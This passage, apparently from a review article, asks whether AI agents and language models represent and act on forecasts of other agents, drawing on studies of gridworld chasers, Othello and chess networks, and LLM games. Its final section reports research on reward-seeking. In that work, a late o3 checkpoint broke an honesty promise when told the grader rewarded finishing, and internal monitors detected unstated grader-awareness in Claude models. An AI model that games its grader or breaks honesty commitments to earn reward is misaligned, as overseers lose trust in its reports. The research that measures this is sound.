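The researchers then trained pairs of artificial agents on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. An explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a chaser earned it mainly for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which received the agent's position and, if the other agent was within the surrounding 7-by-7 area, the other agent's position. Chasers learned to follow the explorer, and they kept a randomly moving partner in view for longer than agents that had not learned to chase.

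For comparison, the researchers trained "non-social" agents that could not see each other and earned nothing extra for collisions. Trained social agents had significantly more shared dimensions. Seeing the same things could have caused the difference, so the researchers also gave non-social agents a view of their partner, either within the 7-by-7 area or across the whole grid. These agents still had almost no shared dimensions. Shared input is therefore not enough to explain the difference, and what the agents had learned to do with it seems to matter.

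Decoders could detect collisions from a social agent's activity and identify whether its partner was approaching or escaping. Chasers whose activity depended more on the explorer's behaviour, after controlling for their own behaviour, also achieved more collisions. This analysis included only the activity that could affect the chaser's choice of action, which makes the correlation more relevant than one based on the whole network. But an explorer is more likely to run away when a chaser is close, so a decoder might use the distance between them to identify an escape.

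The final experiment was an intervention. Let P be a matrix whose columns are the ten strongest shared dimensions, and let r be the chaser's internal state. The researchers replaced r with

r − PPᵀr

before the network computed its next action. They made the change only on the way to the action and left the recurrent memory as it was. Chasers then collided with explorers less often, kept them in view for less of the time and stayed further away from them. Removing a similar amount of variance in random directions had no significant effect.

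So the chasers use activity they share with their partners. This is a clear advance on decoding, but it does not show that they use a forecast. A chaser that always steps towards the explorer's current position would need to know that position, and it would fail in the same way if the researchers removed that information. The shared dimensions also reflect the chaser's own behaviour, and all three measures of the damage concern chasing. It would be useful to know whether the altered chasers also got worse at visiting new tiles, which earned them some reward too.

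Some of the damage may also have built up during play. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an intervention that changes one action in a multi-agent game also changes the history that later decisions depend on. For example, a chaser that makes one bad move may lose sight of the explorer. Zhang and colleagues ran new episodes with the altered chasers, so their results include these later effects. To isolate the effect on a single decision, a researcher could change the state at one step and compare the chaser's choice with the one it would have made without the change.

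To test whether a chaser forecasts the explorer's movement, a researcher could keep the explorer's position fixed and change only where it seems to be heading. Suppose the explorer is three tiles to the right of the chaser and running up the grid. A chaser that tracks only the explorer's position will move right. A chaser that expects the explorer to keep running might also move up to head it off. If the researcher then edited the second chaser's internal state to represent the explorer as running down, that chaser should start moving down. The same edit should make an agent rewarded for keeping its distance move up.

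### Agents trained to predict a partner

Some researchers train an agent to model its partner rather than waiting for a partner model to emerge. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, built agents that search a maze together for a hidden target. One module receives the movements of the agent and its partner and learns to predict where each will be and how far apart. After training, some of its units responded to the agent's own location, some to the partner's and some to both. The researchers call the units that respond to the partner's location "social place cells", after neurons in the hippocampus that fire when another animal is in a particular place.

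Fang and colleagues describe these units as emergent. The term fairly describes how the units came to have different roles, but the training objective specified the partner's future location as a target. This makes it easier to say what the module is supposed to represent. On theories that base content on function, training the module to reduce errors about the partner's location is a good reason to say that its output represents that location and can be false.

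Disabling 20 units that responded to particular distances made the module's distance predictions worse than disabling 20 random ones. This is not very surprising, since some units in a network that predicts distances must carry that information. Removing the whole module is a better test of whether the agents use it, and this made them less efficient and worse at collaborating. The module's distance estimates help determine when the agents communicate, and during training they are used to reward agents for not searching too close together. An agent can benefit from both uses without predicting its partner's next action.

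The researchers also showed that false information can guide these agents. When they replaced one agent's message with a message the agents had previously used for a distractor, the receiver headed for the wrong place. However, the false content was about the target, and the researchers changed the message rather than the receiver's own forecast of its partner.

Other explicit models have different targets. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on labels for a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion. The agents in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) have a separate module that estimates a partner's state when the partner is out of sight, taking into account how far the partner could have moved since the agent last saw it. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains agents to predict a compressed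 version of their partner's reasoning. In all three, researchers know what the internal state was meant to track, but they still have to show that the agent's choices depend on that state.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examine predictions that are closer to the partner's next action. They trained Overcooked agents with many partners in many kitchens and added a second objective, predicting the next state of the game. Since that state depends partly on what the partner does, good predictions require some information about the partner's next move. The trained agents predicted the movements (up, down, left, right or stay) of their partners, including human players, well above chance. Their predictions were more accurate for skilled players than for unskilled ones.

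These agents also carried information about their partner's skill. Their partners came from early, middle and late stages of training, and a linear decoder could identify the partner's stage from the agent's internal state. Its accuracy rose during the episode. The decoder could not identify the stage in agents trained by an earlier method, but those agents had neither the prediction objective nor the variety of partners, so it is unclear which made the difference. Partner skill also affected the agents' actions. In one situation, an agent with a skilled partner put its onion in the nearest pot, but with an unskilled partner it went to another pot so that the two would finish at least one soup.

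The agent has an internal state, z, that summarises the episode so far. One part of its network uses z to choose an action. Another part takes z and the chosen action and predicts the next state. This prediction therefore comes too late to influence the choice. If the agent uses a forecast of its partner's next move, that forecast must already be in z, or the part that chooses the action must compute it separately.

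The researchers found that agents trained without the prediction objective coordinated less well, so learning to predict helps, perhaps because it gives the agent a better summary of both the kitchen and the partner. They write that z captures broad skill level more than a particular partner's intended action, and that they do not fully understand why prediction helps. The study is therefore better evidence that the agents use information about a partner's general skill than that they use a forecast of its actions, even though they were trained to make such forecasts.

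### Changing a belief about another agent

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) altered a network's beliefs about individual agents very precisely, but the network did not itself act. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the symbols produced by two simple automata. Each automaton has a hidden state and responds to the other's symbols. An ideal observer would keep a belief about each automaton, meaning a probability for each hidden state it might be in.

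The researchers proved that if the two beliefs start out independent, they stay independent for an observer who sees every symbol. The observer can then store them separately, which takes fewer numbers. If one automaton has three possible states and the other has nine (counting its latest action as part of its state), a joint belief takes 3 × 9 − 1 = 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs take (3 − 1) + (9 − 1) = 10.

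The transformers stored the two beliefs separately. Linear decoders recovered both almost perfectly from different parts of the activity. When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered belief would predict. Partial replacements had intermediate effects. The method did not work for every pair of automata.

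This is good evidence that the network uses a belief about a particular agent and that the belief can be false. But the network only predicts, so its forecast doesn't guide any further choice. A player may also be harder to alter in this way, because it often cannot see everything its partner does. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one automaton's symbols, an accurate observer could no longer keep the two beliefs separate.

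*Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports an intervention on agents that do play. The agents' network has separate slots for concepts that it learns during training, and one slot seemed to track a particular enemy unit. Switching off this slot reduced the win rate from 100% to 10%. But switching off a slot for the agent's own movement direction had the same effect, and switching off one for its own state reduced the win rate to zero. The agents clearly depend on the enemy slot, but the lower win rate does not show what they use it for. Each result comes from only ten episodes, so a win rate of 10% means a single win.

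The table compares the main studies. The last column shows whether giving the system a false belief about another agent changed its actions as expected from that belief.

| Study | Information about the other agent | Separated from own behaviour | Unfamiliar partners | Removal impaired behaviour | False belief had the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matiisen and colleagues | Final landmark | No | Passed only after shuffled training | Not tested | Not tested |
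| *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* | Speed at two tasks | No | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang, Phi and colleagues, mice | Current behaviour | Yes | Neurons' contributions partly stable | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang, Phi and colleagues, agents | Current behaviour | Yes | Passed with random partners | Yes | Not tested |
| Fang and colleagues | Future location and distance | Partly, since some units respond mainly to the partner | Not tested | Yes | Only for messages about the target |
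| Zhang, Liang and colleagues | Next movement and skill | No | Passed, including with humans | Only when removed before training | Not tested |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Hidden state of each automaton | Does not apply to an observer | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for predictions |

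## Partner predictions in board-game networks and language models

Most of the agents in the previous section earned reward for their own actions, and their training did not require them to predict other agents. By contrast, developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. When that text is a conversation or the record of a game, the next token may come from any participant.

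This guarantees a predictive correlation. Suppose a network reads transcripts of the copying game. Let r be its internal state just before B's move appears, and let q be the probability it then gives to the move that B made. Training reduces the average of −log₂ q, which is called the loss and written L here. No prediction based on r can have an average loss below the uncertainty that remains once r is known, so H(b | r) ≤ L, and therefore

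I(r; b) ≥ H(b) − L

A network that gives a probability of 0.9 to B copying A has a loss of about 0.47 bits against copiers, so r must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about B's next move. The memory, plan and forecast units carry the same amount. Showing this doesn't require a probe, because the network's own output is already a decoder.

But the guarantee covers only the moments when B's move comes next. When A's move comes next, the network is trained to predict that move, and A's habits may be enough to predict it. A network could therefore predict each player well in turn without ever using a forecast of B to choose A's move. If a language model plays as A, a useful test would check whether it already has a state specifically about B before it chooses, and whether its choice depends on that state.

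### An Othello network that predicts both players

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the other player's discs, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules.

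After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorizing whole games can't explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

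| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The flexible probe did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so its success came partly from what the networks had learned. The researchers also adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for a single disc, which changes the set of legal moves. They report that this let them control the network's predictions. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, and that its predictions can follow that representation even when it is false.

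The board probes give much weaker evidence about the next player than about the board. The board is a shared cue, because it limits what the next player can do whether or not anyone is forecasting. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a study of the same network, notes that the training moves were chosen uniformly from the legal ones. If there are eight equally likely legal moves, the uncertainty about the next one is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and no state of any network could reduce it. Othello-GPT predicts which moves are legal, and in random games there is nothing more to predict. The network trained on expert games could in principle predict more, since experts have reasons for their moves, but the probes decoded only the board.

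The title of the 2023 study refers to linear representations, although linear probes had done poorly in the original work. A linear probe's success can depend on how the researcher labels the discs. Suppose a network marks each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the other player. A linear probe for "mine" would succeed, but a probe for "black" would have to combine this mark with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do that, just as logistic regression could not combine the memory unit with the partner's badge.

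A code like this would only track whose turn it is, though it might look like a distinction between self and other. The network predicts both players' moves and is neither player, so the same disc would be "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next.

Later work has strengthened the finding about the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board. The models also learned very similar board features.

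### A chess network's later move and its opponent's reply

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, and it can play strongly without the search. Unlike Othello-GPT, the policy network never has to output the opponent's move, so any forecast of the opponent's reply it contains is there either because it helps select Leela's move or as a by-product.

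Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela's policy network considers future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, Leela plays White and moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and Leela then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's first move and Black's reply are therefore to the same square, while Leela's second move is to a different one.

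Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which Leela rated a different first move highest. They copied the activity on one square from the altered position into the original, then measured the fall in the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

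In the tenth layer, patching the square of Leela's own later move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the squares of the first move and the alteration, lowered them by an average of only 0.55. A probe identified the later move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

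One connection in an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, seemed to carry much of this information. It lets activity on the square of the first move draw on activity on the square of the later move. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections.

So Leela seems to use information about its own later move. Jenner and colleagues did not find the square of the opponent's reply similarly important, and they were unsure why. In 83% of their puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing a sacrificed piece, but they checked that this overlap did not explain the result.

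Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a square. Leela's own moves mattered up to seven moves ahead, although the effect of the seventh was small. When no other move shared the square of an opponent's reply, patching that square never had a significant direct effect. Probes still decoded the opponent's replies with high accuracy. For the first reply, part of this accuracy doesn't depend on training the network, because a probe on a random network also did notably well. The opponent's second reply was harder to decode than Leela's move after it.

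This looks like information that is present but unused, though patching may be a poor test for a forecast of the reply. If a researcher erases Leela's forecast of the opponent's best defence to a good move, that move should look at least as good to Leela as before. Its probability should therefore not fall, even if Leela normally relies on the forecast. Jenner and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. Another is that the reply was usually obvious in their puzzles.

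A better test would be to write a false reply into Leela's internal activity. A researcher could choose positions in which the opponent has two plausible replies, only one of which refutes the move Leela would otherwise play. If Leela uses a forecast of the reply to choose its move, writing in the refutation should make it less likely to play that move, and writing in the weaker reply should make it more likely to.

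The importance of the later move is indirect evidence that Leela takes Black's reply into account. In the example, the rook gives checkmate only after the pawn has taken the knight. But a network could learn "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as a single pattern, with no separate state for Black's reply. Cruz acknowledges that the results don't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

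Even a successful test would not show that Leela represents its particular opponent's reply. The version in these studies receives only the current position, so at most it could represent what a good player would do. The same problem arose with the monkeys, because the human they watched always followed the rule. To separate what this opponent will do from what a good player would do, researchers would need a network that also receives earlier games and an opponent who regularly makes the same mistake. A network that forecasts that opponent's moves should come to predict the mistake.

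Later work also found that look-ahead can operate normally without deciding the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. On these puzzles, patching and probing gave much the same pattern as on solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The last layers had replaced the correct move, usually with a quieter one. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

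A bad move is not good evidence that an agent mispredicted its partner. Leela may predict the right continuation, including the opponent's reply, and still play a different move. A researcher who uses an agent's mistakes to look for misrepresentation therefore has to check whether each one came from a false prediction.

### Language models that play against each other

If language models predict each other by self-projection, they should predict more accurately when they are alike. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) used 276 pairings of 23 models to test whether similar models cooperate better.

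The researchers measured similarity by giving both models the same texts and comparing how their internal activity arranged them. Two models are similar if texts that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint about a secret word and its partner had to guess the word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. More similar pairs also cooperated better in the other games, even after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance.

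As with synchrony between brains, this result doesn't show that either model represents the other's next move. Potter and colleagues measured similarity while the models read texts separately, not while they played. The association was strongest in the early layers, which they think may reflect a shared understanding of words. A guesser that understands words much as the hint-giver does will guess better even if it has no internal state that represents the hint-giver.

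One of their games would suit a direct test well. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer that number is to two-thirds of the players' average. If A chooses x and B chooses y, the target is (x + y)/3, and A misses it by |2x − y|/3. A should therefore choose half the number it expects B to choose, such as 20 if it expects 40.

This makes A's forecast a different number from its plan. A researcher could look for an internal state in A that predicts B's number when A's own number is held fixed, then change that state from "40" to "80" and check whether A's choice rises from 20 towards 40. Potter and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign that a player can anticipate the other's choice, but the score is a weak substitute for this test. Two models that always choose 0 both get the top score without having to predict anything.

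The players see each other's choice and reasoning after every round, so the test would also need partners who differ in how their next number depends on the last one.

Language models raise a further problem because they can play any role. Suppose a model plays as Anna against Ben, and a probe finds a state that predicts Ben's next move. The state might be about the opponent, or it might be about the player listed second in the transcript. To test this, the researcher could keep the same transcript but ask the model to play as Ben. The state should now predict Anna's move if it is about the opponent, but still predict Ben's if it is about the second player.

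The same caution applies to probes for what another agent believes. Suppose that in a story, Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Ben moves it to a box. A probe that outputs "Anna thinks it is in the basket" may only be detecting where the ball was at the start. Adding stories in which Anna watches Ben move the ball separates the two, because the ball starts in the same place but her belief is different. If the researcher then changes the model's internal state to "Anna thinks it is in the box", the model should continue the first story with Anna looking in the box. Its answer about where the ball really is should stay the same, which would rule out that the researcher had changed the model's own representation of the scene.

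A language model's representation of its user is harder to separate from the text the user has written. A probe that classifies a user as a beginner may be detecting short questions and a lack of technical terms. A better test would use beginners who write like experts and experts who write like beginners, with their actual level stated elsewhere in the conversation. Even an internal state that passed this test would represent a lasting trait of the user rather than the user's next message.

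### The action in progress and the next one

Before testing any forecast, a researcher has to decide what counts as the partner's next action. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* shows how much this decision can matter. In that study, language-model planners control a simulated human and a robot doing household tasks together. In some runs, each planner had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

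The two planners make decisions at different times, so the partner is usually in the middle of an action when a planner makes its prediction. For example, the partner may be carrying a cup to a table to put it down. The lenient scoring rule counted both "go to the table" and "put down the cup" as correct, while the strict rule counted only "put down the cup".

Accuracy on the type of action fell by an average of 16.0 percentage points under the strict rule, a relative fall of 36.5%. Some fall was inevitable, because the strict rule accepts one answer where the lenient rule can accept two. If the current and next actions differed, a planner that guessed at random among nine types of action would be right 22% of the time under the lenient rule and 11% under the strict one. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the original accuracy came from recognising the current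 action.

Letting planners see what their partner was doing provides better evidence. With Llama-3.1-70B as the planner, this raised accuracy by about 14 points under the lenient rule but only about 7 under the strict one. When the planners already knew where every object was, seeing the partner still raised accuracy under the lenient rule, by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human. Under the strict rule, the robot's accuracy did not change and the human's fell by 2.8 points. In that setting, seeing the partner helped the planners only to name what the partner was already doing.

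These are the planners' written predictions, and the study did not examine their internal states. But the same problem can arise with a probe. Suppose a researcher labels every moment of a recording with the partner's action one second later. If the partner is still doing the same thing in 90% of cases, a state that tracks only the current action will predict the label with 90% accuracy. Testing the probe only at moments when the partner is about to change actions would remove this advantage.

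It is also unclear how far the planners used their predictions. Asking for predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. For one planner, DeepSeek V3.2, the loss shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points as its predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it acted on them and did worse when they were wrong. But the other planners did not all show this pattern, and asking for a prediction also made the prompt longer and told the planner what its partner could do. To isolate the effect of the prediction, a researcher could replace the written prediction with a false one and see whether the planner's action changes to suit it.

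### Expecting what a grader will reward

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's answers. The grader is an unusual partner because its only action is to give a score after the model has acted. The model's answer largely determines that score, so a probe that predicts the score may be detecting how good the answer will be, even if the model has no expectation about the grader.

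Behaviour is usually no more informative. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to help users and a model that tries to please the grader will give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward or the oversight process and its beliefs about that process guide what it does. A model that has only learned habits that earn high scores doesn't qualify, for the same reason that an agent that just repeats its last move need not represent a partner that copies it.

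To change a model's beliefs, researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior described in them.

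The documents turned out to need a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. In early experiments, they described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that others shared it, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please users.

The measure is the difference in behaviour between the two copies. Let f be one style of code, and let R be the share of answers that use it. G stands for the grader, D for the other party and ¬f for the opposite style. Then

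Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R is the log odds of R. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Log odds are useful here because a style that a model already uses almost all the time has little room to become more common.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

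They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, a model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

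To test whether the late version was just more easily influenced by documents of any kind, the researchers ran 14 programming evaluations in which the documents set pairs of parties against each other. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader in pairs that included it, but their behaviour changed comparatively little in the other pairs. This suggests that training increased the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular.

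A probe could have shown, at most, that information about the grader's preferences was present in both the early and the late version. Højmark and colleagues gave the models false beliefs and found that the models' choices changed accordingly. Most of the studies of reinforcement-learning agents lack this kind of evidence. Højmark and colleagues also predicted the direction of the change, so general damage from the extra training is a poor explanation for it.

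Unlike a probe, the method doesn't locate the belief. Training on documents changes the model's weights, which may alter more than the intended belief. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but acknowledge that other differences between the documents might favour one party. The beliefs also concern a lasting trait of the grader, what it generally rewards, rather than the score it gives any particular answer.

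Models sometimes write out their reasoning about a grader, but Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that such reasoning can also go unwritten. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

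The steering result shows that the state affects behaviour, but a fall in reward alone doesn't show what the state represents about the grader. Combining the two methods would be more informative. The document training produces two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. A researcher could give both copies the same task and patch activity from one into the other just before it chooses. If the patched activity carries the belief, the second copy should switch to the answer that the grader would reward according to the first copy's belief. It should not switch when the task makes clear that nobody will grade the answer.
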